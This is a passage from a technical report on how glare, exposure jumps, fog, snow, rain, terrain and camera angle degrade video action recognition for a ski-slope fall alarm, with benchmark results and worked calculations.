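**Underexposed figures.** A dark skier on grey snow keeps a strong outline, since the jacket is at 26 and the snow at 118. Inside the outline, an arm held across the chest, or one leg in front of the other, may differ from its background by only a few levels. A pose estimator could find the head and feet but swap the knees or guess the elbows, and the knees help distinguish a buckled leg from a bent one. Motion estimates inside the body also become less reliable, because grain changes the pixels almost as much as moving folds in the clothing do. These are predictions based on how such software works, not measured results.

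When the exposure favours the skier, the surrounding snow clips to white and loses its texture. Ski tracks, bumps and small shadows disappear, which removes the reference points for judging how fast someone is sliding. The white spray from a fall can also vanish against the snow. A skier in dark clothes becomes easier to see, but one in a white jacket loses the outline that person detectors and pose estimators need.

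Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames, depends on texture. If a patch is pure white (255) in both frames, it could have stayed still or moved several pixels without any visible difference. Software normally estimates the missing movement by smoothing from neighbouring areas, so snow around a falling skier may appear to move with the body.

When a low sun is in or just outside the frame, some of its light scatters off the lens and any dust or water drops on it. Part of this light spreads over the picture as a thin veil. If the veil adds light equal to a tenth of full white to every pixel at the matched exposure, the jacket rises from level 63 to 108, and the span of its folds falls from 13 levels to 7. The whole skier looks washed out, even parts that were well exposed.

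Stray light looks like thin fog, but its effect doesn't depend on distance, so a skier 10 metres away loses as much contrast as one 100 metres away. It can also change suddenly when the camera turns or the sun comes out from behind a lift tower. Reflections between the lens elements create bright spots that move with the camera and may show up as objects in a motion estimate.

Suppose a camera pans from open snow to a view that is half snow and half dark trees. The scene's average brightness drops by nearly half, so automatic exposure collects almost twice as much light. The snow rises from pixel level 118 to 158 and the jacket from 26 to 39, though neither has changed. A passing cloud can trigger the same kind of correction on a fixed camera.

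Optical flow methods traditionally assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, and an exposure jump breaks this assumption across the whole frame. In the earlier fall alarm example, an ordinary turn changed the brightness inside the skier's box by 20 levels per frame, and the alarm's threshold was 40. If half the box is jacket and half is snow, an exposure jump in a single frame adds about 26 levels, which could push the turn over the threshold. The same exposure change spread over half a second adds about two levels per frame, too little to push the turn over the threshold.

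Shadow can produce similar jumps without any change of exposure. When a skier holding one posture crosses the striped shadow of a row of trees, the skier's recorded level goes from 63 to 18 and back within a few frames. A detector that responds to strong edges may also draw one box around a skier and the shadow the skier casts. At the matched exposure, the border between sunlit and shaded snow is a step of 145 levels, but the jacket differs from its own shadow by only 29.

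### Why software cannot restore clipped detail

Three sunlit surfaces that reflect 30%, 60% and 85% of the light can all record as 255, the maximum 8-bit value, when the camera exposes for the jacket. Software can then darken them but can't separate them again, because any correction applied to the value 255 gives the same output for all three. Gamache and colleagues built software that computes how a scene would have looked at a different exposure, and it limits the use of frames with many saturated pixels because those pixels hold no usable information.

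Dark areas are different because they usually keep the order of their tones. Software can brighten a jacket that spans levels 23 to 30 and make some of its folds visible. But it also brightens the grain and can't create levels between the recorded ones. The shaded jacket in the table would still have only three distinct tones after brightening.

Clipped highlights can sometimes be partly recovered. The sensor's raw data may hold highlights that the conversion to 8-bit video cut off, but only software that runs before the conversion can use them. Sometimes only one or two of the three colour channels clip, and the rest keep some of the shape. A neural network can also fill clipped areas with believable snow texture, but that texture is not evidence of which way the skier was sliding. Because recovery is limited, a slightly dark recording is usually safer for a fall alarm than a clipped one.

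### Action recognition in the dark

No published test of action recognition appears to isolate snow glare. The closest studies cover either action recognition or snow glare, and those on action recognition are about darkness. Many of them use ARID, a collection of clips recorded at night or in poor light. *Seeing in the Dark* (2025) lists ARID's eleven actions, which include walking, running, jumping, pouring and waving. The larger edition, ARID1.5, has 5,572 clips.

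In *OwlSight*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare general recognizers with ones built for dark video. On the dark-video dataset ARID1.5, the general models, all pretrained on Kinetics-400, ranged in accuracy from 34.0% for TSN, an older convolutional network, to 87.7% for the transformer MViTv2-B. OwlSight, which adapts brightness inside the network, reached 94.9%. The gap between the best and worst general models is thus much larger than OwlSight's lead over the best one.

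TimeSformer had the best average in the synthetic tests of Yi and colleagues but reached only 49.4% on ARID1.5, behind the convolutional network SlowFast at 66.8%. A good average over synthetic corruptions evidently doesn't guarantee good results in real darkness. Cheng and colleagues took some scores from earlier papers and reproduced others, so differences in training may explain part of the spread. ARID also has no daylight versions of its clips, so retained accuracy can't be calculated.

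One module of the OwlSight network adjusts the average brightness to a target between 0 (black) and 1 (white). With the rest of the network unchanged, a target of 0.5 gave the best accuracy, while 0.3 gave 90.3% and 0.7 gave 92.8%. Exposure alone can therefore lower accuracy by a few points, even when the model trains on similarly exposed footage.

In the other experiment, Cheng and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps the differences between brightened frames in line with those in the original video. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.0%. When they also removed the module that supports this part, the frame differences looked chaotic, with no clean border around the moving person. This fits the argument about exposure jumps, since uneven brightening makes a still background appear to change.

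Dark footage is still a poor substitute for footage with snow glare. In a night clip the whole frame is dark, but a skier on bright snow is a small dark shape in a frame of normal average brightness. In the example frame with snow at level 118, the average is already about 0.46, so a correction that aims for 0.5 would lift the jacket only from 26 to about 33, when it should be 63. The later stages of OwlSight adapt to local brightness and might do better, but ARID doesn't test them on such frames. Night footage also tends to have both grain and motion blur from long exposures, while a skier in bright sun is dark but sharp.

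Cheng and colleagues assembled a larger collection, Dark-101, with 18,310 clips of 101 actions. They used a darkness score to pick most of the clips from existing collections, including Kinetics-700. A score based on the brightness of the whole frame would miss skiers against bright snow. Chen, Xu and Pan (2026), in *DarkShake-DVS*, recorded 18,041 clips in low light with a violently shaking event camera. Event cameras register changes in brightness instead of taking frames, so this collection tests a different kind of sensor.

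### Snow, sun and camera tracking

The best direct evidence about snow comes from *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well a camera can track its own position. It extends the team's earlier recordings to 59 routes over 13.4 km, more than 70% of which contain snow. The team again recorded several exposures in rotation, so they could compute what each of eight exposure rules would have produced on the same route. They then ran the results through ORB-SLAM2, a program that works out the camera's path by following distinctive points from frame to frame.

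The team walked 42 routes in the winter forest. ORB-SLAM2 completed 26 of them without losing its position when the exposure rule aimed for an average brightness of 50% of the sensor's range, 22 when it aimed for 30%, and 17 when it aimed for 70%. Over all the routes, the two rules that tended towards long exposures gave the poorest spread of points across the picture. Gamache and colleagues attribute this to saturated snow, where the program had difficulty finding points to track.

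Tracking also commonly failed when the exposure changed abruptly, because the program could no longer match points with those it had stored. With the exposure fixed at the start of each route, the program completed 32 of the 42 forest routes, more than with any automatic rule, though its position estimates over the whole collection were slightly less accurate than with the 50% rule. The program failed under all eight rules on three routes filmed on a university campus in September, where there was a lot of sun glare but no snow.

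These results support the predictions about clipped snow and exposure jumps, with some reservations. Motion blur in the longest exposures put the rules that favoured them at a disadvantage. ORB-SLAM2 also sometimes fails at random, and the team named other causes of failure, such as vegetation hitting the lens. Most importantly, ORB-SLAM2 relies on a still background with plenty of texture, whereas an action recognizer relies on the moving person. Clipped snow would probably harm the recognizer less when the skier wears dark clothes, but exposure jumps affect both skier and background.

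### Objects filmed in sun, cloud, rain and snow

For the ground-based part of *UG2*, Vidal, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) filmed still objects such as flower pots and buildings in sun, cloud, rain and snow. They filmed from 30 to 200 feet (about 9 to 60 metres) away and simulated motion blur with a shaking platform. Four image-classification networks, all trained on ordinary photographs, then classified the objects.

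Scores were highest in cloudy weather, followed by sunny and then snowy weather, and rain was clearly the worst. Vidal and colleagues attribute the lower scores in sunny weather to glare, and those in snow to poor light and flakes that partly covered the objects.

The ranking is plausible, but the study provides little evidence about a sunny piste. Its snow condition was snowfall, not sunlight on snow-covered ground. The explanation for the sunny result is also an interpretation, since the team didn't compare sunny clips with and without glare. The objects never moved by themselves, so the experiment couldn't show any effect on motion cues. The networks are also long out of date.

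*eSkiTB* (Vinod, Vishal and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 broadcast sequences for tracking skiers, sorted into ten weather categories, and associates clear, sunny skies with high glare. But a weather label can't isolate glare, because on the same sunny morning a camera facing the sun may record a picture washed out by stray light while one with the sun behind it records a clean picture.

### Why brightness and contrast tests only approximate glare

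The usual brightness corruption raises every pixel by the same amount. Adding 50 levels to the matched frame moves the jacket from 63 to 113 and the snow from 237 to 255. Snow in front of an automatic camera instead darkens the jacket to 26. The small effect of brightness in the benchmark of Yi and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that snow does little damage. A test that darkened the person and left the background bright would be closer to snow conditions, but it would require locating the person in every frame first.

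Contrast corruption pulls all pixels towards the average grey, which roughly imitates stray light. But it doesn't add the grain that comes with real extra light, and the corruption is normally constant throughout the clip. Simulated overexposure, as in the video question answering benchmark of He and colleagues, can reproduce clipped highlights, but not a camera's continual adjustments to the snow as the skier moves through sun and shade.

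## How fog, falling snow and rain hide the action

Fog weakens a picture in two ways. Its droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from the skier to the camera. They also scatter daylight from all around into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the skier. Researchers who simulate fog usually combine the two effects in the atmospheric scattering model:

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*β* · *d*)

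*J* is the light that a point in the scene would send to the camera in clear air, *I* is the light the camera receives in fog, and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission *t* is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the distance *d* or the scattering coefficient *β* increases, and *β* is larger in thicker fog.

If *β* is 0.03 per metre and the skier is 50 metres away, *t* = exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. The veil adds equal light to the skier's jacket and the snow beside it, so the difference between them shrinks to about a fifth of its value in clear air. At 100 metres *t* is 0.05, the level meteorologists use to define the limit of visibility, so visibility in this fog is 100 metres.

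The table applies the equation to the dark jacket and sunlit snow from the exposure example, recorded at levels 63 and 237 in clear air.

| Distance | Transmission | Jacket | Snow | Span of the jacket's folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1.00 | 63 | 237 | 13 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 136 | 236 | 4 |
| 25 m | 0.47 | 178 | 234 | 2 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 208 | 233 | under 1 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 226 | 231 | under 1 |

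*Calculated levels out of 255, with β = 0.03 per metre and fog at 80% of full white.*

The outline stays visible at greater distances than the detail inside it. At 50 metres the jacket still differs from the snow by 25 brightness levels, but its folds span less than one level, so rounding to whole levels erases them. A recognizer could still follow a greyish shape down the slope, but it would have little evidence for judging whether a knee has buckled.

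Distance matters as much as the thickness of the fog. The hypothetical fall alarm that compared brightness changes with a fixed threshold began to miss falls once contrast dropped below two thirds. In this fog, that happens about 14 metres from the camera. The same camera can therefore detect falls just below it but miss them at the top of the run.

Fog adds very little movement of its own. A skier approaching at 15 metres a second comes 0.6 metres closer between frames at 25 frames a second, which raises the transmission by less than 2%. Real fog drifts in banks, so *β* changes with place and time, but a bank usually takes seconds to pass and a skier's fall is over much sooner.

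### Flakes and drops

Falling snow and rain consist of separate particles, whose effect depends on their distance from the lens. If a 4K camera shows a 1.7-metre skier as 170 pixels tall at 50 metres, a 5-millimetre snowflake next to the skier is half a pixel wide, and thousands of flakes at that range blend into a haze that roughly follows the scattering equation. A flake of the same size one metre from the lens is 25 pixels wide, enough to cover the skier's head for a frame.

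Snowflakes near the camera can also appear to move as fast as the people being filmed. A flake falling at one metre a second, five metres from the camera, shifts 40 pixels between frames, as does a skier crossing the picture at 10 metres a second, 50 metres away. A large raindrop falls at perhaps eight metres a second, so at five metres it shifts 320 pixels between frames and, with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, appears as a streak 80 pixels long.

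White flakes hardly show against white ground but can differ from a dark jacket by up to 174 brightness levels, so the false movement is strongest on the person. If flakes cover about 7% of the jacket and land in new places in each frame, 7% of its pixels turn white and another 7% turn dark again. The jacket's pixels then change by an average of 2 × 0.07 × 174, or about 25 levels. The same amount of change caused the invented alarm to classify an ordinary turn as a fall.

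Drops on the lens cover blur one patch of the picture for seconds at a time, so they hide part of the action without adding much movement.

### Why simulated rain hurts more when movement matters

Yi and colleagues' results on synthetic weather fit this contrast between smooth fading and flicker. In simulated rain, five of their eight main networks retained 65 to 74% of their clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics but only 31 to 52% on Mini SSV2, where the labels depend more on movement. In simulated fog, all eight retained a larger share of their clean accuracy on Mini SSV2 than on Mini Kinetics.

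That dependence is a likely reason. Streaks that cover a few per cent of a swimming pool leave the pool recognizable, but a network that measures change between frames also measures the streaks. Fog fades the background that helps recognition on Kinetics, but it does not change the path of an object moving on a table.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a small 3D convolutional network with random noise added to every frame, which made the video flicker. Training on this flicker evidently raised the network's accuracy in rain on Mini SSV2, from 21.9% to 36.5%, but lowered its accuracy in fog, from 38.0% to 25.1%.

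The explanation is incomplete, because three networks didn't follow the pattern. The transformer TimeSformer retained 86% in rain on both collections, X3D-M did slightly better on Mini SSV2, and SlowFast did only slightly worse there. Some feature of a network's design can protect it from streaks, but the tests don't show which. The rain is also synthetic, with streaks placed at random in each frame. That is probably a smaller error for heavy rain, where a near drop soon leaves the picture, than it would be for snow, where a flake can stay in view for a second or two.

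### FogAct, a test with a fog machine

Natural fog makes it impossible to film the same action with and without fog at the same time, so Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a fog machine in *Seeing Through Fog*. They set two synchronized Canon cameras side by side and blew fog in front of only the right one, leaving the left one's view clear.

The FogAct dataset has 9,724 videos in 4,862 pairs, each with one clean and one foggy recording. Volunteers performed 55 actions, from walking and running to nodding, sweeping the floor and hailing a taxi, in ten scenes that include construction sites and academic buildings. The team filmed each action from the front, back, left and right, in light and dense fog. The videos average about eight seconds.

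Liu and colleagues randomly split the pairs into 3,867 for training and about 995 for testing. The comparisons below use two recognizers. ActionCLIP adapts CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to video. FogNet, which Liu's team designed, also starts from CLIP and learns from clean and foggy clips together.

| Recognizer | Training clips | Test clips | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
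| ActionCLIP | Clean | Clean | 86.7 |
| ActionCLIP | Clean | Foggy | 59.8 |
| ActionCLIP | Foggy | Foggy | 75.0 |
| FogNet | Clean and foggy | Foggy | 88.7 |
| FogNet | Clean and simulated fog | Foggy | 71.5 |
| FogNet | Light fog only | Foggy | 66.0 |
| FogNet | Dense fog only | Foggy | 67.5 |
| FogNet | One viewpoint only | Foggy | 52.7 |

The first two rows give the best available evidence of how much fog in front of a lens harms action recognition. The people, places and movements are the same in both tests, and the cameras stand close together, so almost all of the 27-point drop must come from the fog. ActionCLIP retained 69% of its clean accuracy, close to the 67% that TimeSformer retained in simulated fog on Mini Kinetics, although the two fogs may differ in thickness.

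Training on foggy clips recovered 15 of the 27 points, so more than half of the loss came from unfamiliar footage, which the recognizer could learn to handle. The cause of the remaining 12-point loss is less clear. Fog certainly removed some detail, but FogNet's 88.7% suggests that ActionCLIP left some of the surviving information unused.

*Seeing Through Fog* gives two different scores for ActionCLIP trained on clean and foggy clips together, 75.7% in the main paper and 79.7% in the supplement. The supplement is probably right. It lists 75.7% for a version trained and tested on clips with the fog removed by software, so the main paper's figure seems to come from the wrong row. All the figures in the table above agree with the published paper.

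The results of the other training experiments are harder to interpret. FogNet scored 17 points lower when trained on simulated fog instead of the machine's fog. Liu and colleagues made the simulated fog with the scattering equation, using software that estimates how far away each part of the picture is. They conclude that FogAct is harder than simulated fog and closer to practical conditions. The result shows that the two kinds of fog differ, but not which is closer to the fog on a mountain.

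Accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the model was trained on a single fog density, and by 36 when it was trained on a single viewpoint. In both cases the team copied the remaining clips until the training set was as large as before. Copies add no new people, places or movements, so part of each loss may come from having fewer different examples. The gap between dense and light fog, 67.5% against 66.0%, amounts to about 15 test clips and could easily be chance. But the loss from a single viewpoint is large enough that a resort training a recognizer on footage from one camera should not expect it to work at another angle, with or without fog.

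FogNet typically made mistakes on small movements. It labelled 28% of the nodding clips and 26% of the standing clips as shaking the head, but it got every test clip of lunging, mopping and jumping rope right. There were only about 18 test clips per action, so 28% is five clips. Nodding is also easy to confuse with head-shaking in clear video, and Liu and colleagues give no matching breakdown for clean clips. Still, the pattern agrees with the fog calculation, in which fine detail disappears long before the outline. It is also mildly encouraging for detecting falls, which are large movements.

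Liu and colleagues trained and tested 14 existing models on FogAct without first removing the fog, and the accuracies ranged from 11.1% to 83.2%. Fog may not explain the low scores, because a model with 87 million parameters trained on fewer than 4,000 clips could do badly in any weather. The team reports accuracy on fog-free video only for ActionCLIP, so the other models' results don't show how much accuracy they lost to fog.

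### How close machine fog comes to real fog

Liu and colleagues say the videos come from "real outdoor foggy environments", but some of the scenes are indoors and a machine made the fog. The position of the fog matters more than its source. Natural fog fills the whole space between camera and scene, so in the earlier example a skier at 10 metres keeps 74% of the contrast and the trees at 50 metres keep 22%. A cloud just in front of the lens fades both by the same amount, so a recognizer with scene bias would keep more of its usual cues in FogAct than on a foggy slope.

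The supplement's measurements point to another difference from the simple equation. Average contrast fell by about half, from 59.4 in the clean frames to 30.5 in the foggy ones. The supplement's measure of edge sharpness grows with the square of the differences between pixels, so it would have dropped to about a quarter if fog only scaled those differences down. Instead it dropped from 371.1 to 13.6, less than a twenty-fifth of its clean value. Either the fog blurred the edges, or uneven patches of fog added contrast of their own. Drifting patches could also create movement unrelated to the action, though nobody has measured this in FogAct.

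In the first of three checks of realism, the team compared the statistics of FogAct frames with those of five collections of foggy images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. FogAct was closer to every collection than any of three sets of simulated fog. The margin was sometimes tiny, such as 0.13 against 0.14 for VIREDA, a set of six indoor images. One of the five collections, SOTS, is synthetic. The largest margin was for Foggy Zurich, a set of outdoor photographs, where FogAct scored 1.47 and the best simulated set scored 2.79. FogAct was still much further from Foggy Zurich than from the other four collections.

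GPT-4o rated the realism of the fog in FogAct 3.45 out of 5 and that of the simulated fog 2.47. The image-scoring model Q-Align also gave FogAct a higher score.

In the third check, 21 people with at least a graduate-level education rated pairs of images without knowing which was which. FogAct averaged 3.6 out of 5 and simulated fog 2.5. However, the raters judged image quality, and they could have preferred FogAct simply because it is sharper. Its frames are 1920 by 1080 pixels, while the web videos used to make the simulated sets are at most 454 by 256.

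The random split also probably raises all the accuracies above what they would be with new people and places. FogAct has about 88 pairs of clips per action, performed by 11 to 15 volunteers, so each volunteer supplied roughly seven pairs of each action. If a fifth of the pairs go to the test set at random, almost every test clip has a counterpart in training that shows the same person doing the same thing, often in the same place. Splitting by pair keeps only the clean version of a foggy test clip out of training. The 15 points gained by training on fog may be inflated too, since the training and test fog came from the same machine.

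In a small extra test, models trained only on FogAct were run on foggy action videos collected from public websites. FogNet scored 70%, and ActionCLIP fell from 75% on FogAct to 50%. The supplement doesn't give the number of clips, but the models' scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70% could have come from a set of only ten, in which case one clip would separate each model from the next.

### Real rain and snow with action labels

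Outside snow sport, no public dataset appears to have enough labelled clips of people in falling snow to measure how much the snow reduces accuracy. The weather clips that Schiappa and colleagues collected from YouTube are too few and too mixed. Most of the other candidate datasets come from research on self-driving cars and drones.

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016) labels the weather in each clip as clear, snow, rain or cloudy, and also labels what pedestrians do, such as crossing or looking. According to *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), the dataset has 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from about 240 hours of driving. The paper also mentions that hoods and umbrellas can limit what pedestrians see in heavy snow or rain, so the weather may change their behaviour as well as the picture.

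Sakhai, Mazurek and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian intention prediction in Adverse Weather Conditions with Spiking Neural Networks*, divided the JAAD clips into good and bad weather and tested whether networks could detect that a pedestrian was crossing. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random crossing clip a higher score than a random non-crossing clip, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Given nine frames per clip, SlowFast scored 0.75 in good weather and 0.36 in bad weather. A network that classifies each frame and averages the results scored 0.76 in good weather and 0.44 in bad.

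These large drops are weak evidence about rain or snow. A score well below 0.5 means that the network ranked the clips in the wrong order, which poor visibility alone wouldn't cause. Sakhai and colleagues checked the errors and found that they came from particular clips with doubtful labels. In one, a man walks straight across the car's path, yet the network's prediction of "crossing" counts as a mistake under the label. They also describe the bad-weather clips as few and short.

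The same team recorded a larger set in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 117 videos in sunshine and 81 in rain, storm or fog. Given nine frames (0.3 seconds) of ordinary colour video, SlowFast scored 0.99 in sunshine and 0.51 in bad weather. Given 30 frames, a full second, it scored 0.98 and 0.95. A longer view plausibly helps a network separate a walking person from passing rain. But only about 12 of the bad-weather videos, 15% of the 81, were left for testing. On the real JAAD clips, the longer view did not help SlowFast in the same way, and it scored 0.53 in good weather and 0.48 in bad.

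*ROAD* (2021) labels the actions of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in 22 videos, totalling 170 minutes, filmed from a car driving around Oxford. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which introduces a larger follow-up dataset, lists wet roads, rain, snow and fog among the conditions in ROAD. But the original paper sorts the videos into only four categories, which are sunny, overcast, snow and night. The two videos in the snow category show snow lying on the ground.

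The ROAD paper gives no separate scores for snow or rain. The clearest effect of conditions is at night. A network trained without night videos reached a mean average precision of 11.7% at finding and labelling actions in them. Networks tested on sunny and overcast videos reached 21.2% and 26.2%, but their training had included some videos of the same kind. Part of the gap may also come from the different streets and traffic in each group of videos.

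Drone footage offers a wider variety of actions. For *UAV-Human*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) flew a drone over 45 sites, including forests, mountains and farmland, and recorded 119 people performing 155 actions such as digging, cutting trees and calling for help. They filmed in sunny, cloudy, rainy and windy weather, and mention that umbrellas hid people, wind shook the drone, and picture quality was poor in rain and fog. They filmed only in summer and autumn, so the dataset is more useful for studying rain than snow.

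The drone also flew only 2 to 8 metres above the ground. At 10 metres, the fog in the earlier example would leave 74% of the contrast, so even footage from a foggy day would be poor evidence of how fog affects a camera filming a slope from 50 metres away.

Photo collections cover snow better. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes ACDC, a set of Swiss road images with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, plus 1,006 at night. Its labels mark what each part of an image shows, including people, but not what anyone is doing. Researchers could use it to check whether the first stage of a multi-stage recognizer still finds people in snow, but they would need new footage to test whether the recognizer can name the action.

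## How terrain, background and occlusion mislead the recognizer

Even when the picture is clear, a recognizer can make mistakes because it may guess the action from the ground under the skier. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues) gives the example of a network that labels a video as a golf swing because it shows a golf course, although the person is only walking. Snow can mislead a recognizer in the same way. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) cites skiing, which always happens on snow, as a typical case in which the background becomes a shortcut to the label.

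### When snow means skiing

Scene bias can make the recognizer choose the action most common on snow in its training clips, even when the person is doing something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those clips show 19 skiers for every walker. The camera then films someone on a snowy path whose movement is ten times as likely to come from a walker as from a skier. Combining these ratios gives odds of 19 to 10 for skiing, so the recognizer outputs "skiing". If nine in ten people on that path are walking and the rest are skiing, the correct odds are 90 to 1 for walking.

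In the second error, the recognizer misses the action because the ground is unusual for that action. Suppose someone skis on a dry slope of green matting, and the training clips on green ground show 200 runners for every skier. Even if a skier is 50 times as likely as a runner to move that way, the odds are still 4 to 1 for running. In both errors, the recognizer's odds were right for its training videos but wrong for the place where the camera is.

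For a resort's fall alarm, smaller terrain features matter more than the snow. If most of the training falls come from one mogul field, a run covered in bumps, the alarm can wrongly associate bumps with falls, just as it could with the safety netting behind race falls.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often a recognizer names the background's action instead of the person's by placing a person cut from one Kinetics clip on the background of a different action. Slow-Only, a convolutional network, named the person's action in 11.7% of these collages and the background's action in 26.2%. It gave some other answer for the remaining 62%, so the collages evidently cause other errors too.

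Backgrounds that belong to a single action misled CLIP the most. When the background came from an ice-skating video, CLIP labeled the collage "ice skating" 69% of the time and never identified the person's real action. The percentages are consistent with a group of about 49 collages, so the exact rate is uncertain. CLIP also received only the middle frame of each video, so it had no motion information.

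Video language models, the type tested in video question answering, did better but still favoured the background. Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3, an open model with up to 78 billion parameters, five possible answers for each collage. It chose the person's action 45.7% of the time and the background's 48.4%. Larger versions chose the person's action more often, but chose the background's about as often as smaller versions. With more frames, the model chose the person's action more often and the background's less often, which suggests that movement can help counter the background's influence when the model is given enough frames.

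An alarm also has to handle footage of an empty slope. *MASH-VLM* (2025) introduces a benchmark for video language models that includes 601 videos of scenes without any action, to test whether a model reports an action that isn't there. Another 719 videos show real but unusual combinations of action and setting, such as someone kicking a ball on a basketball court.

Removing the background completely can also make a recognizer less accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on 50 Kinetics classes with everything except the person blacked out. The model labelled 2.1% of collages with the background's action, down from 23.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. A fall alarm would probably lose less accuracy than a recognizer that names sports, because detecting a fall depends less on the snow.

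### Separating the background from the person

Clothing and equipment can also mislead a recognizer. Someone carrying skis across a car park looks like a skier in any single frame. Li and colleagues therefore built two sets of test videos, one for static cues in the background (SCUBA) and one for static cues in the foreground (SCUFO).

A SCUBA video shows a moving person cut out of each frame of the original video and placed on an unrelated still image, which may be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or wavy stripes. This keeps the movement but removes the original scene, so high accuracy means that the recognizer depends little on the background. A SCUFO video repeats one frame of a SCUBA video. This removes the movement as well, so low accuracy is better, because any correct answer has to come from the person's pose, clothes or equipment.

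| Test set | Original videos | SCUBA | SCUFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 |
| HMDB51 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 20.5 |
| UCF101, loose cut-outs | 96.2 | 42.3 | 5.8 |
| UCF101, tight cut-outs | 95.5 | 18.8 | 1.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent of Swin-T, a small video transformer. The last row comes from a later study.*

On Kinetics, changing the background lowered Swin-T's accuracy by 32 points. Freezing the person then removed more than half of the remaining accuracy, so movement contributes, but Swin-T still picked the right label out of 400 for 18% of the frozen videos. Li and colleagues combined the two tests by counting a video as correct only if the network labeled the moving version correctly and the frozen one incorrectly. Swin-T scored 25.9% on this measure.

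They also checked that people could still recognize the actions, and paid workers confirmed the labelled action in 85% of the Kinetics SCUBA videos and 96% of those from UCF101. The workers had an easier task than the network, though, because they only had to say whether a given label fitted, while the network had to pick one from hundreds.

The last row of the table corrects a flaw in the UCF101 version. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) noticed in *ALBAR* that its cut-outs were rectangular boxes, which carried along some of the old background, such as the snow around a skier in one clip. When they traced the people closely instead, the accuracy of the same type of network on SCUBA videos dropped to 18.8%. Some of the extra loss may come from the tighter outlines cutting off equipment such as poles along with the snow.

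Real footage of unusual settings lowers accuracy less than these collages do. Li and colleagues tested Swin-T on ARAS, a set of real clips of Kinetics actions in places where they rarely happen. It scored 60.2%, about 14 points below its accuracy on ordinary Kinetics clips. The ARAS clips are different videos, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SCUBA overstates how much accuracy drops when people ski on unfamiliar ground. Li and colleagues designed the tests partly to evaluate StillMix, their method of blending still frames into training clips.

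### How a slope changes the shape of a skier

When a level camera films a 25-degree slope from the side, a skier standing still appears upright, but one gliding straight down leans up to 25 degrees forward, because skis have little friction and the skier balances almost at right angles to the snow. Bending another 30 degrees forward at the hips can bring the torso to 55 degrees from vertical. An alarm that treats any torso more than 50 degrees from vertical as a fall would therefore go off during ordinary skiing.

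The same alarm can also miss a fall, because a skier lying with the head uphill on a very steep 45-degree run is only 45 degrees from vertical. Measuring the body's angle from the slope instead of from the picture's vertical solves both problems. This is easy for a fixed camera beside the run, because the slope's angle in the picture never changes, but harder for one that pans or tilts.

A camera above or below the skier changes the body's proportions. A limb or body of length *L* appears in the picture with a length proportional to

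*L* × sin *φ*,

where *φ* is the angle between the limb and the camera's line of sight. Suppose a camera on a lift tower looks down at 30 degrees below horizontal. A standing skier 1.7 metres tall then appears 1.47 metres tall. The apparent length of a skier lying in line with the camera depends on the ground, if we ignore the thickness of the body:

| Ground | Angle to the line of sight | Apparent length |
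|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30° | 0.85 m |
| Rising away from the camera at 25° | 55° | 1.39 m |
| Falling away from the camera at 25° | 5° | 0.15 m |

*Calculated for a skier 1.7 metres tall.*

A fallen skier looks almost as tall as a standing one on a slope that rises away from the camera, but shrinks to a thin strip on a slope that falls away. A recognizer trained on video from a tower facing one slope could easily fail at a tower facing the other, even if the cameras are identical and tilted by the same amount. *A Critical Analysis on Machine Learning Techniques for Video-based Human Activity Recognition* (2024), a review, notes that many earlier models had been shown to work only from a fixed viewpoint. Movement, lighting, shadow and scale all look different from another angle.

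A skier farther from the camera looks smaller and appears to move more slowly. The skier in the snowflake example is 170 pixels tall and moves 40 pixels per frame at 50 metres. At 200 metres, the same skier would be about 43 pixels tall and move 10 pixels per frame. A recognizer that has learned how fast a fall moves in pixels will therefore misjudge a distant fall.

### What changes the skeleton and what changes only the appearance

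Staged recognizers that work from a skeleton have an advantage here. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) describes skeleton methods as a way to abstract away view-dependent appearance. A skeleton does leave out the colour of the snow or a jacket, but an ordinary one consists of 2D joint positions, which still change with the camera angle.

| Condition | Effect on a flat skeleton | Can simple arithmetic correct it? |
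|---|---|---|
| Different background or snow surface | None, if the front end finds the joints | No correction needed |
| Slope seen from the side | Rotates | Yes, if the slope's angle is known |
| Greater distance | Shrinks, with larger errors relative to the body | Size yes, errors no |
| Camera above or below | Shortens some limbs more than others | No, it needs an estimate of depth |
| Bumps, ramps and trees | Joints go missing or the software guesses them | No |
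| Goggles and helmet | Points on the face go missing | No, but the limbs remain |
| Thick clothing | Estimated joints shift | No |

Thick clothing hides a skier's joints without changing their actual positions. The pose estimator has to estimate where the knee is inside a loose trouser leg, and any error carries into the skeleton. The same pixel error also covers more of the body as the skier gets farther away. Three pixels correspond to about 3 centimetres at 50 metres and 12 centimetres at 200 metres, which is enough to make a straight leg look bent.

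Goggles probably make the software confuse left and right limbs more often, because they cover the face. Common pose estimators mark 17 points on the body, five of them on the face. The face reveals little about a fall, but it helps to show which way a person is turned.

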